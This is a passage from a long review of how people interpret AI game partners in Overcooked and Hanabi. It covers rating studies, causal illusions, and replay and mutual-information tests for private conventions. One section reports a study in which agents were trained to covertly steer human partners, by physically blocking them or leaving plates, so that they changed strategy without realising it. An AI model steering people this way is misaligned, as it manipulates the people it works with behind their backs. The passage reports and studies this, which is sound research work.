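The players still gave the agents mildly favourable ratings in Counter Circuit. On a 1 to 5 scale, they averaged 3.33 for "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" and 3.31 for "My partner attempted to work with me". Both averages are significantly above the neutral 3 in Biswas and colleagues' tests. But the tests used 169 ratings from far fewer people, who each rated several rounds, so the p-values probably make the result look more certain than it is.

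A mildly favourable rating is weak evidence that people imagined cooperation. Players rated the agents as more responsive in Forced Coordination, where the agents did take up more handovers, so the ratings followed the agents' behaviour to some extent. The count also leaves out help that involves no object, such as stepping aside, and this help may be why some players felt that the agent was working with them.

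The figures for handovers that the agents ignored may include onions that were never offered. Biswas and colleagues treat putting an onion on a counter as the start of a handover because the partner could pick it up, but some players may only have wanted to free their hands. The researchers acknowledge that not everyone wanted to cooperate in this way, so they may themselves have read offers into some of these movements.

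A test in Counter Circuit avoids this uncertainty by using a scripted cook, whose fixed plan was to place onions on the middle table for the agent. COLE failed to take up 89 percent of these handovers, MEP 76 percent, and HSP and FCP all of them. COLE averaged 0.6 constructive handovers per game, compared with 4.4 when both cooks followed the plan. It is therefore well established that the agents failed to respond in this kitchen, but less clear how many people mistook their independent work for a response.

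### When an odd move has a purpose

A player who learned to dismiss every odd movement would also make mistakes. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked. In one task, a soup made only from tomatoes earned double points, but the agent's human partner didn't know this. When the person seemed to be going for the onions, the agent stood in the way until they turned to the tomatoes, then went back to its own work.

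In another task, the pair earned double points if the person delivered the soup. The agent put a plate on a counter near the person and left to fetch more ingredients. In the game that Hong and colleagues illustrate, the person then dropped an onion and plated the soup. Unlike the block, which changed which ingredient the person used, the plate changed which job they did. None of the recordings showed anyone using a plate this way, but they did show people putting plates down and people picking up nearby plates, and the training combined the two.

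Either move can influence a player who doesn't read it as a message. Somebody who can't get to the onions may settle for tomatoes without wondering why the agent is there. But training favoured both moves because of how people respond to them, so a player who dismissed the block as a glitch would be wrong and would miss that the agent was steering them. Micah Carroll, who helped create the research version of Overcooked, raised this worry in Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, warning that an AI that blocked people's access to other places or information could be dangerous.

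The best evidence that these agents influenced people comes from a comparison with a scripted cook. Ten people played with each type of agent, and in the blocking task the agent that estimated its partner's strategy did best. According to Science News Explores, it did roughly 50 percent better than the version without such an estimate. When Hong and colleagues replaced the people with a cook that always fetched onions, all the agents scored about the same, so the advantage depended on a partner who could change course.

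The paper also reports that teams earned much more in the last 100 time steps than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, because every team starts with empty pots and would earn less at the beginning anyway.

Other movements can depend on the partner in ways that are harder to spot. In one situation Zhang and colleagues describe in Coordination Ring, the upper pot holds two onions and the right pot holds one. With a well-trained partner, their agent usually dropped its onion in the right pot, which was closer. With a partner from an early stage of training, it tended to carry the onion to the upper pot and complete a soup. The partners in this analysis were programs, but if the agent treats people the same way, a beginner who sees it walk past the nearer pot would be right to suspect that their own play is part of the reason. The walk would be a cue to how the agent had adjusted to them,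 though not a message.

### What players thought a movement meant

No published Overcooked study seems to have asked people what they thought a particular pause, step or block meant. Researchers usually ask people to rate the agent after the game. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), 87 people rated how satisfied they were with their teammate and how well they could predict its intention. A player who guessed the agent's goals correctly but misread every pause could still give a high rating on the second question.

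The newest study has the same gap. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play with six kinds of agent and rate whether each one adapted to them, acted consistently, seemed human-like, got in their way or was frustrating. People rated the researchers' own agent best at adapting and staying out of the way.

Players' comments are slightly more direct evidence of what they were thinking. In the study for *CooT*, an agent that adjusts to its partner over several games, players mentioned its adaptive behaviour nine times, more often than for any other agent. They often noted that its coordination improved as they played. These comments show that players noticed a change, but not how they interpreted any single movement.

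This matters most for the corridor. One player may think the agent stopped to let them pass, another may think it froze, and a third may not think about the pause at all. All three could agree that the agent "frequently got in my way".

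## How do misreadings distort a person's picture of the agent, and why do they last?

A person who thinks the agent stopped in the corridor to let them pass will expect it to give way at the next corner too. The misread pause becomes part of their mental model of the agent, along with their guesses about how skilled it is and whether it responds to them. People's ratings give some idea of this model, and these ratings can differ a lot between agents with similar scores.

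### Similar scores, different opinions

In 2021, Siu and colleagues had 29 adults play Hanabi with two agents. One was SmartBot, a rule-based agent that uses common human conventions. The other was a learned agent trained with Other-Play, which relabels colours to discourage private conventions. After a practice game, each person played three games with one agent and three with the other, without being told which was which. They rated the agent after every game and compared the two at the end.

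Scores with the two agents did not differ detectably (p = 0.71), though a study of 29 people could have missed a moderate difference. But on average, people preferred SmartBot to the learned agent, trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it, and thought it was the better Hanabi player. Only the ratings of mental workload did not clearly favor either agent. Some people found the learned agent undemanding because they had given up on it.

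Three players had very good games with the learned agent, reaching 24 points, yet all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the learned agent and 35 with SmartBot.

One player complained about the learned agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." The agent may have wasted the hints, but Other-Play agents tend to settle on conventions in which a rank hint means "play this card", so a person who used colour hints for this purpose could easily feel ignored. An article about the study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, quotes similar impressions. One participant called the rule-based agent dumb but workable, and said the learned one understood the rules but didn't move like part of a team.

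None of these ratings measures misreading itself. People may dislike a partner because they misunderstand it, or because they correctly see that it has just thrown away a useful card.

### Do experts misread more?

Siu and colleagues classed 19 of the players as experts and 10 as novices, based on the players' own reports of their experience. The experts rated the learned agent lower than the novices did on teamwork, comfort, team performance, and how well player and agent understood each other's intentions. The two groups rated SmartBot about the same. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, experts also gave up on the learned agent more often.

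The researchers suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. In Hanabi, much of this knowledge is of conventions. A novice who is told about a red card learns that it is red, but an expert may also ask why the partner chose this card, why now, and whether the hint is really about a different card. Each convention the expert knows gives them another way to misread the hint.

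This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Experts are also better at noticing real mistakes, and they may expect more from a partner. Siu and colleagues found that experience was significantly correlated with the score in games with SmartBot (r = 0.25) but not with the learned agent (r = 0.19). These correlations are too close to show that experience helped less with the learned agent. A test would need to record what players thought each hint meant, or pair the same agent with experts who had learned different conventions.

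The larger 2025 study by Siu and colleagues asked its 241 participants how familiar they were with Hanabi, but the published analysis doesn't break the ratings down by familiarity. Participants gave SmartBot and the Other-Play agent comparable teamwork ratings. This may simply reflect a less experienced group, since only 93 participants rated their familiarity at 4 or higher on a 7-point scale, and the novices in 2021 had also rated the two agents alike.

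### Which agents people rated highly

The 2025 study used eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, then rated both. Siu and colleagues added up the answers to six statements about teamwork, trust, predictability, future performance and understanding in both directions, for a teamwork rating of up to 35 points. Learned agents from Off-Belief Learning got some of the highest ratings, so people do not reject agents just because they are learned. The first level of Off-Belief Learning plays almost entirely by the literal information, which leaves fewer private conventions for a person to misunderstand.

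The researchers also measured how the agents behaved in games with other programs and compared this with people's ratings. These are some of the correlations, leaving out an agent that chose its moves at random:

| Property of the agent | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---:|
| Link between one player's action and the partner's next action | 0.33 |
| Variety of its actions | 0.30 |
| Score with separately trained agents of the same kind | 0.23 |
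| Score with the person | 0.20 |
| How often it discards a card it knows is playable | −0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with agents of other kinds | 0.05 (not significant) |

The property in the first row is the mutual information between two consecutive actions, $I(a^A_t; a^B_{t+1})$. It measures how much player A's action at time $t$ reveals about what player B does next. Agents with intermediate values received the best ratings. Two of the agents with the highest values were unpopular, and Siu and colleagues suggest that they may coordinate from turn to turn in ways that people can't follow. We would expect this pattern if private conventions were the cause, but the measure doesn't distinguish private conventions from ordinary ones.

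Without the random agent, only seven agents remain. Every property except the score with the person has just one value per agent, so several properties could correlate with the ratings by chance. The table is better evidence that the score explains little of people's opinions than that any other property explains more.

Players could also click a button marked "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". Of the plays they questioned, 43 percent used a card that was certain to fail given the information the agent had. Of the discards they questioned, 13 percent threw away a card that was certain to be playable given that information. Most of the questioned moves were therefore not blunders of these two obvious kinds. Some were probably bad for other reasons, and others may have worked with the agent's training partners. Even playing a card that is sure to fail can be useful, since Foerster and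 colleagues' learned agents sometimes did so to pass on information. A person who attributes such a play to incompetence misses the information it carries.

### Goals that nobody rewarded, and learning that nobody saw

Observers make both kinds of mistake when they watch an agent that is still learning. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) first asked nine people to think aloud while watching videos of a program learning to cross a frozen lake, drawn as a grid of squares. Observers said that the agent wanted to explore, remembered where the holes were, and followed a system. They also inferred that it was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although safety was not part of the reward.

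This inference is partly right. A fall through the ice ends the attempt without a reward, so the program learns to avoid holes, but only as far as this helps it collect the reward. Someone who thinks it values safety for its own sake will be surprised when it takes a risky shortcut that increases its expected reward.

The agent on the lake looked like an elf, and the researchers asked what was going on in its "brain", which probably encouraged people to describe a mind. For a second study, they replaced the elf with a cleaning robot and added a robot arm that had to push a box of medication across a table. The 34 participants read a description of each task and its rewards before they gave 816 written answers. Some still added aims of their own, such as placing the box safely for the patient. The arm's reward depended only on how close the box was to its target and on whether it got there.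 (The questions still asked what goals the robot had, although some people answered that it had none.)

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) reexamined the same 816 answers in *Grounding Insight* and also found the opposite mistake. Observers often mistook exploration for randomness, a lack of goals or a failure to learn. One wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all." Others overlooked gradual improvement or thought a success was accidental. The paper describes these patterns without counting them, so it isn't known which mistake was more common or whether the same people made both.

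Agents often explore by taking random steps, so people who call exploration random are partly right, but it is a mistake to conclude that the agent isn't learning from those steps.

The cleaning robot's learning was also hard to see because of how its method, Q-learning, spreads information. The program keeps an estimate $Q$ of the reward that each action will eventually bring. After a step, it moves the estimate a little towards what it has just found out:

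$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[r_t + \gamma\, \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's situation, $a_t$ its action and $r_t$ the reward it receives. The maximum is the highest estimate for any action $a$ in the next situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose a corridor has five steps and a reward of 1 at the end, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the values from Hilpert and colleagues' simulation. All the estimates start at zero. The first success changes only the estimate for the last step, which rises to 0.1. The second success raises the estimate for the step before it to 0.0095. The estimate for the first step doesn't change until the fifth success. Somebody who watches the agent move back and forth at the entrance will see no improvement during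 the first four successes, even though it has learned something from each of them.

In the second study, Hilpert and colleagues found that observers' estimates of how much the robots had learned rose over time and roughly followed the robots' real progress. Observers mainly misjudged the causes of particular stretches of behaviour. Such mistakes can still do damage if the observer is also the teacher. A teacher who thinks a learner is stuck may tell it to try something else just as it begins to make progress.

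### Intention, liking and skill

People who see more intention in an agent also tend to like it more and think it plays better. In a Hanabi experiment with three rule-based agents, Eger and colleagues asked participants after their first game how intentional the agent seemed, how much they enjoyed playing with it and how good it was. Rated intentionality was correlated with enjoyment (Kendall's τ = 0.45) and more strongly with rated skill (τ = 0.52).

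Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of participants in which the person who saw more intention also gave the higher second rating, minus the share in which that person gave the lower one. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.52 would mean that the first case held for 76 percent of pairs and the second for 24 percent.

These results don't show that people like an agent more when they over-read it, because two of the three agents did choose their hints for the action they wanted from the partner, so some of the people who saw more intention were right. A good score may also have led people to rate the agent more generously on all three questions. But if seeing intention does raise people's opinion of an agent's skill, a person who imagines a clever plan behind a habit will trust the agent too much when the habit doesn't help.

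An agent that acts on people's hints may also be more enjoyable. Among the participants who scored between 13 and 18 points, 10 of the 14 who played with Full rated their enjoyment at 3 or more out of 5, compared with 7 of the 33 who played with Intentional. The only difference between the two agents is that Full reads intentions into the hints it receives. The groups are small and the difference in enjoyment is uncertain (p = 0.08), but it fits the complaint about the learned agent that threw information away.

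Some players even take the program for a person. Liang, Proft and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI teams*, tested Implicature AI, a rule-based Hanabi agent that draws on Grice's account of conversation. According to Siu and colleagues, the only significant survey result was that people were more likely to mistake this agent for a human. Someone who makes this mistake has good reason to apply the conventions they use with human partners. Those conventions would work fairly well with an agent built on Grice's ideas, but badly with one that has its own conventions.

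Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* that people have to see an AI partner as at least minimally goal-directed before they can feel that they are on a team with it. Seeing goals in an agent leads people astray, but on this view, designers who prevented it would also keep people from feeling that the agent is a partner.

### A tap that predicts nothing

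A false belief about an agent can survive even after the person has watched it for a long time, because the agent's behaviour often seems to confirm the belief.

Suppose that an Overcooked agent has a habit of putting its onion on the counter and picking it straight up again. A player calls this a "tap" and thinks it means that the agent is about to swap sides of the kitchen. Over 50 comparable moments, the following happens (the numbers are invented):

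| | Agent swaps sides | Agent stays |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tap | 28 | 12 |
| No tap | 7 | 3 |

The agent swaps sides after 28 of the 40 taps, or 7 times in 10. It also swaps sides in 7 of the 10 moments without a tap. Psychologists measure such a connection with the difference between the two rates:

$$\Delta p = P(\text{swap} \mid \text{tap}) - P(\text{swap} \mid \text{no tap}) = \frac{28}{40} - \frac{7}{10} = 0.$$

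The tap is unrelated to whether the agent will swap sides, but the player has seen the prediction come true 28 times, more than half of everything they saw.

Matute, Blanco and colleagues review two decades of their experiments on this kind of mistake in *Illusions of causality* (2015). Typically, participants see records of fictitious patients, some of whom took a drug. The patients recover equally often with and without it, yet many participants conclude that the drug works. People give extra weight to cases in which the supposed cause and the outcome occur together, so the illusion is stronger when either is frequent.

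If the agent tapped in only 10 of the 50 moments, and still swapped sides 70% of the time whether or not it tapped, the player would see 7 coincidences instead of 28. The difference $\Delta p$ would still be zero, but the belief should be weaker. A learned agent that has a constant habit and does its job well is close to the worst case, because both the habit and the events that seem to follow from it are common.

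A simple learning model, the Rescorla–Wagner model, shows why such a belief would fade slowly. The player divides the credit for a swap between the tap and everything else that is always present, such as the kitchen itself. Each time, the strength $V_i$ of every element that is present changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,(\lambda - V_{\text{total}}),$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 if the agent swaps sides and 0 if it stays, $V_{\text{total}}$ is the combined strength of everything present, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta$ control the speed of learning. In Matute and colleagues' simulation, $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.3 for the possible cause but only 0.1 for the background. With these values, a single tap followed by a swap gives the tap a strength of 0.24 and the kitchen 0.08.

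Moments without a tap correct this, because any swap is then credited to the kitchen alone. The kitchen's strength gradually approaches 0.7, the rate at which the agent swaps sides with or without a tap, which leaves nothing for the tap to explain. But such moments are rare when the agent taps very often. The model predicts that the illusion will eventually disappear, but people still showed it after 100 trials.

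Even a player who compares the two rates can be misled by chance. If the true chance of a swap is 70 percent, an agent will swap sides in five or fewer of 10 moments without a tap about 15 percent of the time. The tap would then appear to raise the chance by 20 percentage points or more. Most people probably don't make the comparison. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* describes the idea that people judge causes by how strongly two events are linked in memory, without asking whether there is a better way to find out.

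### How people's own responses protect a belief

When participants in these experiments decide who gets the drug and want the patients to recover, they tend to give it often. They then see few patients recover without it, so they believe in it more and go on using it. Matute and colleagues call this a vicious circle. When they told participants to test the drug and give it in only about half the cases, people were much better at noticing that it did nothing.

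In the same way, an Overcooked player who thinks an approaching agent is asking for room, and always steps aside, never finds out whether it would have taken another route. Players who want a good score have little reason to stay put and see, since they could end up delivering one fewer soup.

A spectator could come to believe the same thing. In one experiment, some participants chose when to give the drug, while others watched the same sequence of choices and results. Both groups developed the illusion to a similar degree. The illusion depended more on how often they saw the drug used than on whether they had chosen to use it.

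Hanabi players get clearer feedback, because either a card fits or the pair loses a life. But a card can fit even if the hint wasn't a request to play it. Even with Outer, people who played a card right after a hint succeeded about seven times in ten, which was enough to sustain the belief that its hints were requests.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on causal illusions with a game-playing agent. Players have expectations about cooks and kitchens that participants don't have about an invented drug, and these may weaken or strengthen an illusion. Still, the pattern in the table requires only a frequent habit, a frequent event and a person who remembers the times they coincided.

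### When a false reading comes true

So far, the agent's policy has stayed the same. If the agent keeps learning while it plays, the person's mistake can change what the agent does.

Suppose that the player now steps aside after every tap to let the agent through. The tap takes two time steps. When the agent is about to swap sides, a clear path saves the pair five steps, so tapping first gains them three. When the agent is going to stay where it is, a tap just wastes two steps. Reinforcement learning will therefore make taps more common before a swap and less common at other times. After a while, the same 50 moments might look like this:

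| | Agent swaps sides | Agent stays |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tap | 32 | 3 |
| No tap | 3 | 12 |

The agent now swaps sides after 91 percent of taps and in 20 percent of the moments without one, so $\Delta p$ has risen from 0 to 0.71. The player's belief was false when they formed it and is now largely correct. The tap has also become a signal, because training favoured it for its effect on the partner. Biologists call a similar process ritualization, in which a movement that animals made for another reason becomes a signal because others respond to it.

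The player doesn't have to respond every time. If they step aside with probability $q$, a clear path saves $b$ steps and a tap uses $c$, then tapping before a swap is worthwhile whenever $qb > c$. With these numbers, $q$ has to be above 0.4. The agent must also be able to detect when it is about to swap sides, and it must tap often enough to learn that tapping helps. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate of a tap's value would move 88 percent of the way to the new value after 20 taps. Agents with large neural networks usually learn much more slowly than this, and a player might well give up on the idea before the agent learns.

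The agent may also learn something different from what the person means to teach. Hilpert and colleagues recount experiments by Ho and colleagues in which people trained a learner with rewards and punishments. People used rewards to communicate, much as a teacher says "good" when a pupil gets a step right. A reinforcement learner treats the same reward as something to collect, so it can repeat a loop of actions that keeps earning praise but doesn't mean what the person thinks it means.

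No study of Hanabi or Overcooked seems to have traced how a misreading develops from a person's first mistaken response into a signal that both partners use. But the process follows from how reinforcement learning works, and it resembles the way programs trained together form private conventions, except that one partner is a person.

This can't happen with an agent whose policy is frozen, because training has already fixed the probability of a tap in each situation. However often the player steps aside, the agent will still tap just as often before it stays as before it swaps sides. If the policy has a memory, it can respond to what the partner did earlier in the game, but only in ways it learned during training, so only the person can adapt. In Siu and colleagues' 2021 study, people scored about five points more in their second set of three games than in their first, which the researchers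 attributed to people adjusting their play.

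## Why do misread moves make failures hard to diagnose, and which tests help?

Suppose a person and an agent lose a life in Hanabi right after the agent gives a hint, and a designer wants to prevent a repeat. The designer may need to change the agent, teach the person, or leave both alone. The game record often doesn't show which of these is right. The person's explanation doesn't show it either, because it already includes their interpretation of the hint.

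### Four causes of one failed play

In an invented game, the red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack is empty. The person holds two red cards and three others, and has had no hints about any of them. The agent says "red". The person plays the older red card, which is a red 4, and the pair loses a life. The newer red card, a red 2, would have fit, and so would the blue 1 that the person drew last.

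| Cause | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative hint read as an instruction | The agent picked a card at random and named its colour, and the person took this as a request to play | Make the agent choose hints for their effect, or warn the person |
| Private convention | The agent's training partners would have understood "red" as "play your newest card", the blue 1 | Retrain the agent, or teach the person its code |
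| Sound hint misapplied | Both players follow the rule that a hint to several cards asks for the newest of them, but the person mixed up the order | Make the order of the cards easier to see |
| Reasonable gamble lost | The person expected nothing from the hint beyond its literal content, and took a chance | None |

The gamble could have been sensible. If the person could account for every red card except two 2s, one 3 and one 4, two of those four cards would fit. The older red card would then have an even chance of fitting, which may be worth taking late in a game with lives to spare.

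The record contains the same hint, play and lost life in all four cases. Looking at the other cards doesn't help distinguish them, because the person held the blue 1 and the red 2 whether or not the agent meant to draw attention to them.

The final score is even less useful, because it adds up everything that happened in the game. It can also depend on the scoring rule. Fukushima and colleagues compared games people played with rule-based agents to games between rule-based agents. When running out of lives counted as zero, the games with people averaged 3.5 points less. When those games were scored by the cards already on the stacks instead, the games with people averaged 0.4 points more, a difference too small to rule out chance.

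Fukushima and colleagues also sorted people's failed plays by the number of hints that had pointed to the card, its literal risk and the lives left. Apart from failures on the last life, which they grouped separately, the most common kind was playing a hinted card that was more likely to fail than to fit. These plays made up 51 percent of failures with Outer, 46 percent with Intentional, 45 percent with Full and 40 percent with another person. The most common kind of failure was therefore the same whether or not the partner considered the effect of its hints. The researchers warn that their labels do not establish why a play failed.

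A person's account of what happened is good evidence of how they understood the hint, especially if the designer asks before the card is turned over, but it is poor evidence of how the agent chose the hint. Someone could naturally say "It told me to play my red card" after misreading a random hint, missing a private code, or confusing the order of their cards. Even the gambler may remember the hint as bad advice once the card has failed.

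### Replaying the agent with different hidden cards

When the agent is a program, the designer can return to the moment of the hint and change the cards in the person's hand, which the agent can see but the person cannot. If the hint changes with those cards while everything the person could see stays the same, the choice of hint carries information about them.

To test for the private convention, the designer keeps both red cards and changes only the newest card, replaying the moment 100 times with a card that fits and 100 times with one that doesn't. "Red" points to the same two cards every time, so its literal content doesn't change. If the agent says "red" in 80 of the first hundred replays and 20 of the second, its use of the hint clearly depends on a card that isn't red.

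Conditional mutual information measures the strength of this connection. Let $S$ be the situation the person can see, $C$ the hidden card and $A$ the agent's action. Then

$$I(A;C\mid S)=\sum_s p(s)\sum_c p(c\mid s)\sum_a p(a\mid c,s)\,\log_2\frac{p(a\mid c,s)}{p(a\mid s)}.$$

The fraction compares how often the agent takes an action with a particular hidden card and how often it takes that action overall. In the example there is only one situation, and the agent says "red" in half of all the replays. By symmetry, both kinds of card contribute equally, which gives

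$$0.8\,\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\,\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

The result would be 1 bit if the hint always revealed whether the newest card fits, and 0 if the agent said "red" equally often in both cases. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) uses the same quantity for the agent's goal instead of the hidden card. Adding it to the training objective produces agents that reveal their goals if its weight is positive and hide them if its weight is negative.

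Many learned agents calculate a probability for every action, so the designer can read off how likely "red" is with each card without running hundreds of replays.

The next step is to put the original newest card back and replace the red 2 with a red 3, which doesn't fit. If the agent now says "red" much less often, its hint depended on the red 2, which the person should have played. If neither replacement changes how often the agent says "red", the hint was probably uninformative about both cards.

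The rule-based agent Outer shows that this isn't quite enough. It looks for a playable card and then names its colour or rank at random, so swapping the red 2 for a red 3 would change its hint. But it doesn't check whether the hint also draws attention to the red 4. The designer has to replace the red 4 with the other red 2 to find this out. Intentional rejects "red" while the 4 is there and could use it once both red cards fit, whereas Outer would hint "red" half the time in either case.

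#### Why ordinary game logs can mislead

It may seem easier to look through old games and count how often a red hint came when the newest card would fit. The trouble is that other things change during a game. Suppose an agent gives red hints more often early on, when new cards are also more likely to fit, but never takes the newest card into account. Its red hints might be distributed like this (the numbers are invented):

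| Stage of the game | Red hints when the newest card fits | Red hints when it doesn't |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Late | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| Both together | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

The agent says "red" 60 percent of the time early in the game and 20 percent of the time late, whatever the newest card is. But the newest card fits more often early, so someone who pools the stages will find red hints nearly twice as often when it fits, and may conclude that the agent has a code. A person who learns from experience can make the same mistake.

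In a replay, the newest card is convenient to change because none of the agent's earlier moves can have depended on it. If the designer changes an older card, the agent might have acted differently several turns earlier and never reached this position. For an agent with a memory, the designer would also have to check those earlier moves.

Changing a card can also change which hints are legal, because a hint has to point to at least one card. The hints of an agent that picks legal hints at random will therefore depend slightly on the hidden cards, even though the agent has no code. In simulations by Fukushima and colleagues, this alone produced convention gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points.

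They used a related replay to check that their rule-based agents weren't peeking at their own cards. They kept what an agent could see fixed in 1,719 situations and tried 111,642 different arrangements of the cards it couldn't see. No agent changed its action. The same test caught all four agents they had built to peek.

### Is anybody responding to the message?

An agent shows positive signalling if its hint depends on a hidden card, even if no partner uses the information. Positive listening requires the partner to behave differently because of the message. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found that learned agents can show positive signalling without positive listening.

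Researchers used reinforcement learning to train pairs of agents on games in which each agent picked one of two, four or eight actions. The payoffs changed at random every round, and both agents could see them. Before acting, the agents sent each other a symbol, and sending it did not reduce their payoffs. After training, an agent's symbol gave information about its next action, much as if it were announcing its plan.

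Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs with scrambled messages. Whatever an agent sent, its partner received a random symbol, so the messages couldn't help anybody. The agents still "announced" their actions just as well. The table gives the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

| Version | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
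| Partner receives random symbols | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The last two rows show why this happened. One network produced both the message and the action. To choose an action, it had to sort situations by which action they called for, and the part that produced messages used this sorting even when that part was untrained. With separate networks, the connection between message and action almost disappeared.

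The partners made little use of the messages. When Lowe and colleagues changed a message in the ordinary pairs, the other agent's choice hardly changed in 89 percent of the two-action games and nearly all of the eight-action games. A separate network that was given the payoffs could predict an agent's action about as well without the message as with it.

These messages were cues rather than signals. A designer who ran only the replay test on such an agent would find a dependence and might mistake it for a private convention. Lowe and colleagues suspect this can happen whenever messages and actions share part of a network, though they don't claim it happens often. The same thing seems less likely with Hanabi hints, which use up a token and often give the partner information it has no other way to get.

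The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that a receiver can ignore even an informative message, so a researcher testing for listening has to change the message and watch the receiver. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) turns this comparison into a training reward. At each step, an agent simulates other actions it could have taken, calculates how each would have changed the other agents' behaviour, and receives a larger reward for actions with a larger effect. This training favours moves that partners respond to, so a puzzling move by such an agent is more likely to be a signal.

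Switching the messages off after training to see whether the score falls can give the wrong answer. A neural network may do badly just because it has never seen a game without messages, as the Overcooked agents did badly when there were plates on several counters. Lowe and colleagues recommend training one pair of agents with messages and another without them from the start.

The other shortcut is to count which action follows each message and ignore the situation. Suppose an agent always truthfully announces its action and its partner always picks the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs, which change between rounds, so over many rounds the partner picks each action equally often after each message. The counts then show no connection between messages and actions, even though the partner uses every message to choose its action.

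A researcher can also test whether a person played a card because they read a hint as a request or because the odds seemed good. In the failed play, the person learned that two cards were red and immediately played one. A second version of the game could give the same hint several turns earlier, with the visible cards arranged so that the risk implied by the hint's literal meaning is the same when the person decides. Someone who considers only the odds should still play the card, while someone who read the hint as a request should be less likely to. Memory could also explain a difference, since a recent hint may be easier to remember.

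A person may listen to an agent's signals but decode them incorrectly because the agent uses a private convention. A test that checks only whether the agent signals and the person listens would miss this failure.

### When the convention gap has to be zero

Replays need access to the agent. The convention gap can be calculated from game logs alone, and Fukushima and colleagues proved that it is zero over a large enough number of games if three conditions hold:

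1. Every order of the deck is equally likely.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what each action openly reveals.
3. The player acts only on what they have seen in the game.

A partner meets the second condition if it picks one of the player's five card positions at random and names that card's colour, but not if it prefers to point out playable cards.

To see why the gap must be zero, let $h$ be one possible order of the deck. After seeing the game so far, the player should believe in it to the degree

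$$P(h\mid \text{game so far})\propto P(h)\,P(\text{players' choices}\mid h).$$

The first factor is the same for every order because the shuffle is fair. Under the other two conditions, the second factor is the same for every order that fits what has happened. The players' choices therefore don't make any remaining order more likely than another. The literal failure probability counts those orders equally, so it is the true chance of failure. Over many games, the cards fail as often as it predicts.

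The older red card from the failed play has a literal failure probability of 50 percent. Suppose the agent says "red" with probability 0.8 when that card fits and 0.2 when it doesn't. A card played after the hint will then fail 20 percent of the time, so the gap is 50 minus 20, or 30 percentage points. If the agent instead used "red" as a warning, with those probabilities reversed, the gap would be minus 30 points.

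If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap proves that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards beyond the choices' literal content. This is evidence of what Lowe and colleagues call positive signalling. It doesn't prove that the player understood the signal or even noticed it. With a limited number of games, the measured gap can also differ from zero by chance.

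To check the calculation, Fukushima and colleagues simulated about 2.06 million plays with partners that satisfied the second condition. The gap was minus 0.01 points. With partners that hinted at playable cards, the gap rose to between 1.15 and 15.5 points, depending on the partner and on how the player chose cards.

The other two conditions can fail in real games. The five fixed decks in the human experiment violated the assumption of a fair shuffle, but the main differences between the agents remained after excluding the games that used them. Players on hanab.live might also have chatted, noticed a pause or seen the deck before, and the logs can't rule this out.

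The proof also applies only to groups of plays selected by what was visible at the time, such as all plays right after a colour hint, and not to groups selected by what happened later, such as failed plays or plays from high-scoring games. A set of failed plays will always have a negative or zero gap, since all of them failed. So a researcher can use the gap to show that an agent's hints are informative in general, but not to explain why the red 4 failed.

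#### Why a zero proves so little

A player who plays only cards that are certain to fit has a literal risk of zero and a failure rate of zero, whatever the partner does. The gap is then zero too, so a gap of zero does not prove that the partner's choices were uninformative. In Fukushima and colleagues' simulations, four of the seven rule-based agents played only certain cards. They made 35,496 plays without a failure, and their gaps were zero even when their partners chose hints to point out playable cards.

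Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out. If half the plays after a red hint came from the agent that uses it for cards that fit and half from the agent that uses it as a warning, the gaps of plus and minus 30 points would average zero, even though both agents would be giving the player useful information.

This happened with learned agents from Off-Belief Learning, whose higher levels read more into past moves. When a first-level agent played with a fifth-level partner, its overall gap was just 0.1 points. Sorting its plays by the number of hints that had pointed to the card gave a different picture:

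| Hints that had pointed to the card | Share of plays | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4% | −19.5 |
| One | 31% | +2.5 |
| Two or more | 65% | +0.3 |

The large negative gap on the cards without hints disappeared in the average because hinted cards, with their small positive gap, were much more common.

### Blocking a suspected convention

If two partners rely on a convention, blocking it should lower their score. But blocking any common move tends to lower the score, because the agent has to take an action it rated lower. A fair test therefore needs to compare this drop with the drop from blocking moves unrelated to the convention.

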